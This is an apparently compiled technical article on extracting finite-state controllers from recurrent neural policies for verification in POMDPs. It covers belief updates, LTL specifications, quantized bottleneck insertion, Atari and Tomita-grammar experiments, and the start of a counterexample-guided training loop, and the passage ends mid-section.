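# Extracting finite-state controllers from recurrent policies to verify behaviour in POMDPs

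## What are recurrent policies and finite-state controllers, and why convert one into the other?

A recurrent policy is a neural network that chooses an agent's actions using a memory, a vector of real numbers that the network updates with each observation. A finite-state controller is a policy whose memory can take only finitely many values, so one can draw it as a diagram of nodes and arrows. Extraction means building a finite-state controller that imitates a trained recurrent policy. Researchers in planning and formal verification do this because, given a mathematical model of the environment, a computer can calculate exactly how likely a finite-state controller is to reach its goal or cause a collision. For the network, they usually have to estimate these probabilities from simulated runs.

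Agents need memory when they cannot see everything that matters. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot in a large office building whose sensors sometimes report a corridor as a corner. The robot has a map but cannot tell where it is from its latest sensor reading alone, so it has to remember some of what it has seen and done.

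### A model with hidden states

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, an initial state s₀ and a transition function T. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. This probability depends only on the current state and action. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a finite set Z of observations and a function O that assigns an observation O(s) to each state s. The agent receives only O(s), not s. Many authors let the observation be random. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* that a known transformation reduces this general case to the deterministic case, with a polynomially larger state space.

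In a simple example, a corridor has a sign at its entrance that reads "left" or "right", each with probability 1/2. The corridor cells beyond the sign all look the same. Each step from one of these cells leads to another such cell with probability 0.95 and to a junction with probability 0.05. At the junction, the agent must turn in the direction given by the sign.

As a POMDP this has nine states: start, sign-L, sign-R, corridor-L, corridor-R, junction-L, junction-R, and two final states, goal and fail, which the agent never leaves. Corridor-L can stand for every cell behind a left sign because the cells are indistinguishable. The two signs produce different observations, but corridor-L looks the same as corridor-R, and junction-L looks the same as junction-R. The agent can only walk forward until it reaches the junction, where it turns left or right. It crosses 20 corridor cells on average,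 but there is no upper limit, and in about 0.6 per cent of runs it crosses more than 100.

By the time the agent has to choose, it has an observation history: the sequence z₀, z₁, …, zₜ of everything it has received so far, which most definitions combine with the actions it took. A policy in the widest sense is any function from such histories to probability distributions over actions. A memoryless policy ignores all but the latest observation. In the corridor every memoryless policy succeeds with probability exactly 1/2. At the junction it turns left with some fixed probability p, whichever sign came before, so its chance of success is

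½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½.

Kaelbling and colleagues note that randomising can help a memoryless agent, because it then sometimes acts differently in places that look alike, but here the choice of p makes no difference.

Remembering a fixed number of recent observations helps somewhat. An agent that keeps the last ten, including the one at the junction, still remembers the sign if it crossed at most eight corridor cells. Otherwise it must guess, so its success probability is 1 − ½ · 0.95⁸, or about 0.67. The agent needs to remember only a single bit, but it must do so for the whole length of the corridor.

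The classical summary of a history is the belief, a probability distribution b over states, where b(s) is the probability that the environment is now in s given everything the agent has seen and done. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s) if O(s′) = z, and b′(s′) = 0 otherwise.

To update its belief, the agent passes the old probabilities through the transition function, rules out the states that would have produced a different observation, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the history would improve the agent's decisions. In the corridor, the belief is simple because an agent that has read the sign knows which side it is on. In other problems the belief never settles. Kaelbling and colleagues give a four-cell example in which three cells look identical and the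 agent starts with probability one third on each. After one move east that does not reveal the goal, the three probabilities are 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second such move they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736, and until the agent sees the goal it cannot rule out any of the three cells. A policy that acts on beliefs therefore has to cover a continuum of possible inputs.

### Continuous memory and finite memory

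A recurrent policy replaces the exact belief with a learned summary, the hidden state h, which is a vector of d real numbers. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a policy by two functions, a memory update f and an action function g:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ), and the probability of taking action a is g(a | hₜ).

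The memory update combines the old hidden state with the new observation, and the action function turns the result into probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the numerical parameters of both. The usual designs for f are the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), two network layers built to hold information over many steps. Some versions also feed the agent's last action into the update, including the one in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021). In the corridor, a network could learn to make one component of h positive when it reads "left" and negative when it reads "right", keep that sign, and use it at the junction.

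A finite-state controller (FSC) does the same with a finite memory. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) defines an FSC as a tuple (N, n₀, γ, δ), where N is a finite set of memory nodes, n₀ is the initial node, γ is the action rule and δ is the memory-update rule. When the controller is in node n and the agent observes z, the agent takes action γ(n, z) and the controller moves to node δ(n, z). A k-FSC has k nodes, and under this definition a 1-FSC is a memoryless policy. In a stochastic controller, γ and δ return probability distributions instead of a single action and node.

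For the corridor two nodes are enough. Call them ℓ and r, and let the controller start in ℓ.

| Node | Observation | Action | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ or r | start | forward | unchanged |
| ℓ or r | "left" | forward | ℓ |
| ℓ or r | "right" | forward | r |
| ℓ or r | corridor | forward | unchanged |
| ℓ | junction | turn left | ℓ |
| r | junction | turn right | r |

Nodes can also record what the agent has done. Carr and colleagues give a five-state example in which the agent starts in one of three states that look alike. Always going up reaches the target with probability 1/3. A two-node controller that goes up, then down, meets a requirement that this probability be at least 0.9.

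The action rule can follow one of two conventions. In a Mealy machine, the action depends on the node and the current observation, as in the table above. In a Moore machine, it depends only on the node, so the observation first moves the machine to a new node, which then determines the action. *Finite-State Controllers Based on Mealy Machines for Centralized and Decentralized POMDPs* (Amato, Bonet and Zilberstein, 2010) compares the two. Any Moore machine has an equivalent Mealy machine with the same number of nodes, but converting from Mealy to Moore can multiply the number of nodes by the number of possible outputs. The Moore version of the corridor controller needs four nodes, two that walk forward while holding the direction and two that turn, which is fewer than the six allowed by the general bound (two nodes times three actions). A one-node Moore machine behaves the same way whatever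 the agent observes, so it is weaker than a memoryless policy.

Authors use the names differently. Carr and colleagues apply "Moore machine" to a controller whose action depends on both the node and the observation, which Amato and colleagues would call a Mealy machine. Definitions also differ on whether the memory update depends on the last action and whether it uses the observation from before or after the move. These differences do not change what finite memory can achieve in principle, but a node count is hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used.

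### Saying what the agent must do

A specification joins a property of runs to a threshold on its probability. For the corridor one might require

P≥0.9 (◇ goal),

which reads: with probability at least 0.9, the agent eventually reaches the goal. Junges and colleagues use the slightly richer reach-avoid form P>λ (¬B U G), which requires that with probability above λ the agent reaches a state in the set G without first entering a state in the bad set B. Other specifications bound an expected cost or reward.

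Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the language for the part inside the parentheses. Its formulas start from atomic propositions, which are labels such as "goal" or "collision" that are true or false in each state. They combine these with "and", "or" and "not", and with four operators about time:

- ○φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- □φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- ◇φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
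- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some step, and φ holds at every step before it.

The operators can be nested, so short formulas can express quite involved tasks. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) lists the common patterns. The safety property □¬collision means that no collision ever happens. The formula □◇charged means that the agent recharges infinitely often. The response property □(alarm → ◇stopped) means that a stop eventually follows every alarm.

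### The induced Markov chain

Once a policy makes every choice, only chance remains. The POMDP and the policy together form a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. When the policy is an FSC, the states of this induced Markov chain are pairs (s, n) of an environment state and a memory node. Take such a pair and write z for O(s). The agent takes action γ(n, z), the environment moves according to T, and the controller moves to δ(n, z). Hence

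P((s′, n′) | (s, n)) = T(s′ | s, γ(n, z)) if n′ = δ(n, z), and 0 otherwise.

For a stochastic controller one averages over the actions and multiplies by the probability of the memory move:

P((s′, n′) | (s, n)) = δ(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ γ(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a).

Neither formula includes histories or beliefs, because the pair contains everything that affects the next step. A POMDP with |S| states and a controller with k nodes have at most |S| · k pairs. For the corridor and its two-node controller, the maximum is 18 pairs, nine of which are reachable.

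Let x(s, n) be the probability of eventually reaching a target set G from the pair (s, n). Then:

- x(s, n) = 1 if s is in G;
- x(s, n) = 0 if no path from (s, n) leads to G;
- x(s, n) = Σ P((s′, n′) | (s, n)) · x(s′, n′) in all other cases, summing over all pairs (s′, n′).

This is a system of linear equations with one unknown per pair. A graph search must first find the pairs that cannot reach the goal. For instance, the fail state leads only to itself, so its equation would reduce to x = x, which every number satisfies.

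For the two-node controller the equations take a few lines. At the junction the agent turns correctly, so x(junction-L, ℓ) = 1 and x(junction-R, r) = 1. In the corridor behind a left sign,

x(corridor-L, ℓ) = 0.95 · x(corridor-L, ℓ) + 0.05 · x(junction-L, ℓ).

Subtracting the first term on the right from both sides leaves 0.05 · x(corridor-L, ℓ) = 0.05, so x(corridor-L, ℓ) = 1. The same calculation gives x(corridor-R, r) = 1. Each sign leads to its own corridor with the right node in memory, and therefore

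x(start, ℓ) = ½ · x(sign-L, ℓ) + ½ · x(sign-R, ℓ) = ½ + ½ = 1.

The controller succeeds with probability 1, compared with 1/2 for every memoryless policy. A corridor of unlimited length reduces to one equation per side, because the same pair recurs at every cell.

The equations also show how much a memory error lowers the probability of reaching the goal. The pair (corridor-R, ℓ) has value 0, because an agent that holds ℓ after passing a right sign always turns the wrong way. If a stochastic controller stores the wrong node with probability 0.02 when the agent reads the sign, then x(sign-L, ℓ) = 0.98 · 1 + 0.02 · 0 = 0.98. The right sign and the start also have value 0.98, so this controller satisfies P≥0.9 (◇ goal) but violates P≥0.99 (◇ goal).

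Probabilistic model checkers, the best known of which are PRISM and Storm, build the chain and solve such systems automatically. According to Carr and colleagues, the technique scales to Markov chains with billions of states. For richer LTL formulas, the tool first pairs the model with an automaton that tracks progress on the formula, which again reduces the question to reaching certain states. The answer is exact for the model, but it applies to a physical system only as far as the model describes that system correctly.

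### Why the network gives no finite system

One can try the same construction with a recurrent policy by pairing each environment state with a hidden state. From the pair (s, h), the network computes h′ = f(h, O(s)), and the chain moves to (s′, h′) with probability Σₐ g(a | h′) · T(s′ | s, a). Every pair still has finitely many successors, but each step may produce a new hidden state, so the number of reachable pairs may be infinite.

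The corridor makes this visible. Write hᵢ for the hidden state that the network carries into the i-th corridor cell behind a left sign. The equation for that cell is

x(corridor-L, hᵢ) = 0.95 · x(corridor-L, hᵢ₊₁) + 0.05 · x(junction-L, hᵢ₊₁).

Each cell's equation refers to the unknowns of the next cell. With the two-node controller, the memory stayed at ℓ, so the equation referred back to the same unknowns. If the network's memory drifts slightly at every cell, each equation introduces new unknowns and the system never closes, even if the network always turns the right way.

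Model checking explores a state space exhaustively, so the space must be finite. For an arbitrary policy, however, Junges and colleagues define the induced chain with one state for every finite path through the environment, which makes it an infinite tree. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues observe that a controller with unrestricted memory can make even a finite system infinite, while a finite-memory controller keeps it finite. Policies that map beliefs to actions have a similar problem. Hansen (1997), in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, remarked that nobody knew a method for computing the value of such a policy, whereas computing the value of a finite-state controller was straightforward.

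A computer stores each component of h in finitely many bits, so the set of hidden states is finite. But with d components of 32 bits each, it can have up to 2³²ᵈ members, too many for its finiteness to help in practice. Hudák and colleagues call the exact value of a recurrent policy intractable in general and note that simulation is the usual substitute. Simulation works well for averages but is less informative about rare failures. If 10,000 independent runs all succeed, a failure probability of 0.03 per cent is still compatible with the data at the 95 per cent confidence level.

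### Checking a policy and finding one

Evaluating a given controller means solving at most |S| · k linear equations, which takes time polynomial in that number. Finding a good controller is much harder. A deterministic k-FSC specifies an action and a next node for every combination of node and observation, so there are (k · |A|)^(k · |Z|) possible controllers if every action is available in every state. With five nodes, four actions and ten observations, that is about 10⁶⁵. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that finding the best deterministic controller of a given size is NP-complete. For randomised controllers, the problem is complete for ETR, a class between NP and PSPACE that contains the problems equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

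Without a limit on memory, no algorithm can decide in general whether a plan exists whose success probability exceeds a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* and extended the result to infinite-horizon POMDPs under several measures of reward. Their proof starts from probabilistic finite automata, machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random. It was already known to be undecidable whether some string leads such a machine to accept with probability above a threshold. An agent that receives no useful observations faces the same problem, except that it chooses a sequence of actions instead of a string of symbols.

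An optimal policy may need unlimited memory, so a search through ever larger controllers can keep improving without ever reaching it. Hansen showed that if later rewards are discounted, his algorithm finds a controller within any chosen distance of the optimum after finitely many iterations. At the time, however, an exact iteration was feasible only for problems with no more than about ten or fifteen states, actions or observations.

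### Why convert a network into a controller

Extraction is useful because a policy can be found without the finite memory and the model that checking it requires. Planners that work from the model have to search a very large space of beliefs or controllers. A single belief update takes time quadratic in the number of states, and the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the length of the run. Reinforcement learning avoids both searches by training a recurrent network on simulated runs, and Hudák and colleagues argue that, with careful engineering, it scales to environments beyond the reach of existing POMDP solvers. The network applies what it learns from one observation to similar ones, and no one has to decide in advance how many memory nodes the task requires.

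The trained network then provides candidates. An extraction method turns it into a finite-state controller, for example by forcing the hidden state through a layer that can take only a few discrete values, and a model checker computes exactly how that controller performs. The undecidability result does not rule out this approach, because the method is not guaranteed to find a satisfactory policy whenever one exists. Carr and colleagues describe their version as sound but not complete. It may fail to produce a controller that meets the specification, but the verification results for any controller it does produce are correct. Small controllers also need little memory to run, and an engineer can read them.

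In the corridor, extraction would ideally recover the two nodes ℓ and r from a network whose hidden state is a different vector at every cell. Solving the linear equations then shows that the controller succeeds with probability 1. Carr and colleagues say explicitly that such guarantees for the controller do not directly carry over to the network.

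## How does quantized bottleneck insertion turn a recurrent network into a finite-state machine?

Quantized bottleneck insertion replaces the continuous memory of a trained recurrent policy with a code made of a few discrete values. Koul, Fern and Greydanus introduced the method in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018). They train a small network to compress each hidden state into a code and rebuild the hidden state from it. They then insert this network into the policy's memory loop, so that everything the policy remembers has to pass through the code. Because the number of possible codes is finite, recording which code follows which gives a finite-state machine. The idea of making hidden states discrete is much older, and early work had already run into the main difficulty, that a network's memory is only approximately discrete.

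### Clusters and grids in the 1990s

In the early 1990s several groups trained small recurrent networks to recognise formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey a rule. One popular rule allows any string of 0s and 1s that does not contain 000. A finite automaton with four states can check this rule, so researchers knew which automaton to look for inside the network.

In *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (1993), Zeng, Goodman and Smyth recorded the hidden activations of such networks at every step of every training string. These activations formed clusters, and the network jumped from cluster to cluster as it read a string, much as an automaton moves between states. They used k-means clustering to find the centre of each cluster and treated each centre as a state. To find a transition, they set the hidden units to a centre, fed in a 0 or a 1, and took the centre nearest to the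 result as the next state. They then merged redundant states with a reduction algorithm. The resulting machines were equivalent to the smallest automata for the languages in question.

However, the clusters were not stable. In 14 of 15 trained networks, they began to merge once the test strings became much longer than the training strings, and they eventually became indistinguishable. Rounding the memory after training did not help. When Zeng and colleagues added rounding, one network's accuracy on its own training set fell from 100 to 85 per cent. Das and Mozer explain in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* that quantizing after training has a general weakness, because learning takes no account of the later quantization.

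Zeng and colleagues therefore rounded during training as well. Each hidden unit could pass only the value 0.2 or 0.8 to the next time step. For the language without 000, the network used six memory points, which reduced to the expected four states. It stayed stable on strings of any length. Training took about 30 per cent more passes through the data. Because rounding has no useful gradient, they substituted the gradient of a smooth curve, which they called a "pseudo gradient". In a longer article, *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks* (1993), they proposed the same rule for other networks with hard thresholds.

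*Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) divides the space of hidden activations into a grid without changing how the network is trained. Cutting the range of each of N hidden units into q equal intervals gives q^N boxes. The algorithm starts from the network's initial state, feeds in each possible symbol, and records which box the network lands in. It repeats this from each newly reached box, using the first hidden state that landed there to represent the whole box. It stops when every box it has reached has a transition for every symbol. In a worked example with two units and three intervals, the search finishes without visiting all nine boxes.

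Different values of q can produce different automata. Omlin and Giles recommend the smallest q whose automaton classifies every training string correctly. They tested this rule on 25 networks with eight hidden units, trained on 1,000 strings that a ten-state automaton had labelled. On random strings of 1,000 symbols, the networks misclassified 4.59 per cent on average, and the automata chosen by the rule only 0.02 per cent. The automata therefore described the language more accurately than the networks did. But they classified at least 4.5 per cent of the long strings differently from their networks, so they would have been poor predictors of the networks' rare mistakes.

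### A network that compresses the memory

Koul and colleagues list two limits of this earlier work. It dealt with recognising languages, where the output is "accept" or "reject", and the automaton it produced was only a separate proxy for the network. They wanted discrete parts inside the network itself so that they could continue to train it. They report that they could not obtain high-performing policies for Atari video games by training with discrete memory from the start, although ordinary recurrent networks learned the same games relatively easily.

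The method starts by running a trained recurrent policy many times in its environment. Each step yields two stored vectors, the hidden state and the observation features, which the network's early layers compute from the raw observation. The number of possible Atari screen images is practically unlimited, so the observations have to be made discrete along with the hidden state.

The next step is to train a quantized bottleneck network, or QBN, on each of the two sets of vectors. A QBN is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted middle layer. An encoder E turns the input x into a short vector, a function called quantize rounds each component to −1, 0 or 1, and a decoder D tries to rebuild x from the rounded vector:

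b(x) = D(quantize(E(x))).

Training makes b(x) as close to x as possible. If it succeeds, the rounded vector is a discrete code that preserves most of the information in x. Like Omlin and Giles's grid, a QBN divides the space of hidden states into regions, but training determines the boundaries, which need not be straight or evenly spaced. Koul and colleagues chose three levels, hoping that people could read them as negative, absent and positive influence.

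The components need to lie between −1 and 1 before rounding. The usual function for this purpose is tanh, but tanh is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1. Even small corrections during training then push a unit away from zero, and the middle level becomes hard to learn. Koul and colleagues instead use

1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x).

At zero, the slopes of the two terms are 1.5 and −1.5, so they cancel and the curve is flat there. At x = 0.3, tanh is 0.29 and the new function is 0.08. Rounding to the nearest level turns inputs between about −0.79 and 0.79 into 0, compared with −0.55 to 0.55 for tanh. For large positive inputs, the function approaches 1, as tanh does.

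Rounding also interferes with training. A network learns by computing how a small change in each parameter would change the error, but a small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the encoder receives no correction. A poster about the method by Koul and colleagues presents the straight-through estimator as the solution. The network still rounds when it computes its output, but the training algorithm treats the derivative of the rounding step as 1 when it passes the error signal backwards.

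Suppose the encoder produces 0.6, which rounds to 1, and the reconstruction would improve with a smaller value. The true gradient is zero, so it leaves the 0.6 unchanged. The straight-through gradient lowers it a little at each update until it falls below 0.5 and the code changes from 1 to 0.

In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) studied the estimator for two-level units and credited it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They call it clearly biased. It has the right sign for a single layer of such units, but this is not guaranteed when the signal passes back through more hidden layers. Still, in their small experiment on handwritten digits, it had the lowest test error of the methods they compared, 1.39 per cent. The justification is therefore mostly empirical, and one has to check whether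 each QBN's reconstructions are good enough.

### Putting the bottleneck into the loop

Using a trained QBN only to label the original network's hidden states would not produce a deterministic machine. The network would still compute with the full vectors, so two hidden states with the same label could move to different labels after the same observation.

Insertion removes this ambiguity. Koul and colleagues place the hidden-state QBN between the output of the recurrent layer and its input at the next step. They place the feature QBN between the early layers and the recurrent layer. If uₜ stands for the features at time t and f for the memory update, the original network computes hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, uₜ). The modified one computes

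hₜ = f(b_h(hₜ₋₁), b_u(uₜ)),

where b_h and b_u are the two QBNs. The vector b_h(hₜ₋₁) depends only on the code of hₜ₋₁, and b_u(uₜ) depends only on the code of uₜ. The next hidden state, and therefore its code, is completely determined by these two codes. The action also depends only on the new memory code. Koul and colleagues call the result a Moore machine network, and it is a Moore machine in the strict sense.

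In the corridor example, the hidden states in successive cells after a left sign might be (0.84, 0.11), (0.81, 0.14) and (0.79, 0.16). Suppose the encoder gives all three the code (1, 0), and the decoder maps this code to (0.82, 0.13). As long as the update from this vector again produces the code (1, 0), the modified network enters every later cell with exactly the same memory vector. The linear equations then close, which they did not for the original network.

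The same mechanism can destroy information the agent needs. If the slow drift in the hidden state encoded the number of cells passed, a code that stays at (1, 0) would erase that count. Small reconstruction errors can also add up, because the memory passes through the bottleneck at every step.

Koul and colleagues found that the modified network often performed almost as well as the original right after insertion. Where it did not, they trained it further on the recorded runs. This fine-tuning teaches the network to match the original's probability distribution over actions rather than to earn a higher reward, because the aim is to represent the original policy. Training on the full distribution was significantly more stable than training on the chosen action alone. The distribution contains more information than the action. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 lead to the same most likely action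 as 0.99 and 0.01, but only in the first case is the network close to choosing differently.

### From codes to a small machine

A bottleneck with B units of three levels has 3^B possible codes. Two units give 9 codes, and 64 units, one of the sizes in the Atari experiments, give about 3.4 × 10³⁰. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that this is only an upper bound on the number of memory states, since some values of the hidden state may never occur. A run can add at most one new code per step, and a policy that returns to similar situations will often return to the same code. In Pong, the networks with 64 memory units visited only 373 and 380 codes.

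To build the machine, Koul and colleagues run the modified network and record four items at each step: the previous memory code, the feature code, the new memory code and the action. They then make a table with a row for each of the p distinct memory codes and a column for each of the q distinct feature codes, where each entry gives the next memory code. They fill in only the transitions seen in these runs, whereas Omlin and Giles's search tried every symbol from every state it reached.

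For the corridor, suppose that a two-unit bottleneck produces only five of its nine possible codes. The table might look like this, with a dash for each combination that never occurs.

| Memory code | Action | start | "left" | "right" | corridor | junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | forward | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | – | – |
| (1, 0) | forward | – | – | – | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | forward | – | – | – | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
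| (1, 1) | turn left | – | – | – | – | – |
| (−1, 1) | turn right | – | – | – | – | – |

The last two rows are empty because the run ends after the turn. Only seven of the 25 entries contain a transition.

A machine like this usually has more states than it needs. Minimization merges states that have the same action and no conflicting transitions. Here the action in both (0, 0) and (1, 0) is to walk forward, and no observation occurs in both rows, so they can merge. This leaves the four-node Moore version of the corridor controller described earlier. Merging (0, 0) with (−1, 0) instead would also be valid. For minimization, Koul and colleagues cite a 1959 algorithm by Paull and Unger for machines with incomplete tables.

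They also merge observations that have the same effect in every state. Both kinds of merging preserve the machine's actions, but Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) objected in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that merging can combine situations that mean quite different things to a person.

### Tests with a known answer

Koul and colleagues first applied the method to problems where they knew the smallest correct machine. In their Mode Counter environments, the hidden mode has four possible values, each with a matching action. The agent earns a reward only if it chooses the matching action at every step of the episode. Each observation is a number between 0 and 1. At informative steps, it falls in the quarter of that range assigned to the current mode, and at all other steps it is random.

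There are three versions:

- In Amnesia, the mode can change at every step and every observation is informative, so the agent does not need memory.
- In Blind, no observation is informative, but the modes follow a fixed schedule, so the agent has to count steps.
- In Tracker, only the first step of each mode is informative. The agent must remember the mode and count how long it has lasted, so that it knows when to use the next observation.

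The networks had eight memory units and learned to imitate the optimal policy without error. Koul and colleagues then tried bottlenecks of four and eight units for both the memory and the features, 12 cases in all. Four of the modified networks were perfect immediately after insertion, and seven more became perfect after fine-tuning. The largest improvement was in Blind, where one network rose from 78 to 100 per cent. In these 11 cases, minimization recovered exactly the known machine: four states for Amnesia, ten for Blind and ten for Tracker. It reduced one of the Tracker machines from 91 states to ten.

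In the remaining case, Tracker with the two smallest bottlenecks, accuracy stayed at 98 per cent and the minimized machine had 50 states instead of ten. Either bottleneck alone gave perfect results, so the authors attribute the loss to the combined errors of the two. A small loss of accuracy can evidently accompany a large change in the machine's structure, because minimization also preserves the faulty transitions.

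The second test used the Tomita grammars, seven languages over 0 and 1 that had served as a benchmark since the 1980s. The agent reads a random string of up to 50 symbols and must choose "accept" or "reject" at the end. Since the input consists of only two symbols, Koul and colleagues needed no feature QBN. They inserted memory bottlenecks of eight and 16 units for each language, which gave 14 machines. For the fourth language, the one without 000, the two machines had 17 and 18 states before minimization and four each afterwards. Zeng and colleagues had also reached four states for this language, starting from six.

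Eleven of the 14 machines matched the known minimal automata. The other three failed for two different reasons. The fifth grammar requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. With 16 memory units, the method reduced 316 states to the correct four, but with eight units the machine had 96 per cent accuracy and 115 states after minimization. The original network was perfect on this grammar, so the bottleneck caused the failure. The sixth grammar requires the difference between the numbers of 1s and 0s to be a multiple of three. The original network reached only 99 per cent accuracy, and extraction cannot be expected to recover a correct automaton from a network that has not quite learned the rule. The extracted machines had 11 and 12 states instead of the three needed.

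### Six Atari games

Nobody knew in advance what the machines for Atari games would look like. Koul and colleagues trained policies with 32 memory units on greyscale images of 80 by 80 pixels, using the reinforcement-learning algorithm A3C. To give the QBNs more varied data, they let each policy play for a random number of steps and then made it take some random actions. They tested four combinations of bottleneck sizes, with 64 or 128 units for the memory and 100 or 400 for the features, and the ranges in the following table cover all four.

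| Game | Score of original network | Score directly after insertion | Final score of machine | States before minimization | States after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
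| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

In Pong, the smallest machine has three states and ten observation symbols and keeps the maximum score of 21. Each state corresponds to one action, and each observation leads to the same state regardless of the current state. The policy therefore does not use its memory. The machine needs three states only because a Moore machine requires at least one state per action.

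The machines for Bowling and Freeway have a single observation symbol, which means that these policies ignore the screen. The Freeway policy always moves up. The Bowling policy performs an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop. Koul and colleagues remark that this is hard to discover by watching the Bowling policy play. The Freeway machine describes the trained network and not the game. Koul and colleagues list a Freeway score of 30.3 for an earlier algorithm, so always moving up was far from the best available policy.

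Such policies can succeed because the games in these experiments were deterministic, so the same sequence of actions always produced the same sequence of screens. Danesh and colleagues later found that all the policies they had trained on seven deterministic Atari games could be reduced to fixed sequences of actions without losing points. Determinism also makes the transition table easier to complete, since a machine that follows a recorded run will meet only situations from that run, whereas in an environment with random transitions it may meet others.

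The method worked less well on Breakout and Space Invaders. In Breakout, the original network scored 773 and the best machine scored 423, about 55 per cent as much. In Space Invaders, the machines scored between 57 and 79 per cent of the original network's 1,820 points. Larger bottlenecks did not reliably improve the scores, and the best Breakout result came from the smallest combination of bottleneck sizes. Koul and colleagues traced the losses to poor reconstruction in rare parts of the games. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The modified network, unlike the original policy, did not press it, and the game timed out.

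The training objective helps explain this. A QBN is trained to minimize its average reconstruction error over all recorded steps, so even a very bad reconstruction of a situation that makes up one step in 10,000 adds little to the average. That error can still lower the score enormously, because the agent misses all the points it would have earned afterwards. The paper calls for training methods that preserve the information in rare but critical states.

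For every game and bottleneck size, the fine-tuned network, the machine read from its table and the minimized machine have the same score, so building the table and minimizing it did not reduce performance in these tests. The entire drop in score came from forcing the network's memory and features through discrete codes, and fine-tuning recovered only part of it.

Koul and colleagues developed the method to explain recurrent policies, and judged the machines by game scores and by what their structure revealed about memory. They did not verify any specification, and mentioned the analysis of formal properties only as future work. Verification would have required a finite model of each game with known transition probabilities, which their experiments did not use. When such a model exists and has finitely many observations, the feature QBN is unnecessary, as it was for the Tomita grammars. Carr,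 Jansen and Topcu adapted the hidden-state QBN to this setting in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020), so that a model checker could examine the extracted controller.

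## How is an extracted controller checked against a requirement, and what happens when it fails?

A model checker combines the extracted controller with the POMDP and computes the probability that the resulting Markov chain meets the requirement. If this probability is too low, the same computation shows in which situations the agent is likely to fail. In three papers published in 2019, 2020 and 2021, Steven Carr, Nils Jansen, Ufuk Topcu and their co-authors developed a training loop that uses this information. Depending on the failures, the loop either gives the controller more memory or trains the network on new data.

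### From hand-designed to extracted memory

In the first version, people designed the controller's memory and the network supplied only the actions. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, began with a single memory node. They queried the trained network for a probability distribution over actions for each observation and used these distributions as the controller. If this controller was not good enough, they chose more nodes and wrote a memory-update rule by hand, such as moving to the next node whenever an observation repeats. They then trained the network on sequences that included the current node and read off one distribution for each pair of observation and node.

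Adding nodes helped up to a point. On a 4 × 4 grid with a moving obstacle, the probability of reaching the goal safely rose from 0.82 with one node to 0.91 with two and 0.92 with four. On a 10 × 10 grid, it rose from 0.79 with one node to 0.85 with four, then fell to 0.81 with eight. A rule written in advance may store information the task does not require, and extra nodes then give the network more to learn without any benefit.

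*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* replaced the hand-written rule with a QBN, so the memory structure comes from the network itself. The extracted controllers did much better in larger problems. In a maze with 12 rows, an extracted controller with five nodes took 23.02 steps on average to reach the goal, while a hand-designed controller with 11 nodes took 100.21. In the smallest maze, the hand-designed controller was slightly better, with 4.31 steps against 4.33, because its two nodes happened to match the structure of an optimal controller.

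In 2021, Carr and colleagues added a record of the agent's progress on its task. Their paper also gives the fullest description of the loop.

### Training data from a policy that sees the state

The loop starts from a network that already acts reasonably well. Carr and colleagues train this network to imitate a policy that can see the state, rather than using reinforcement learning. They call this approach QMDP, after an approximation that Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995).

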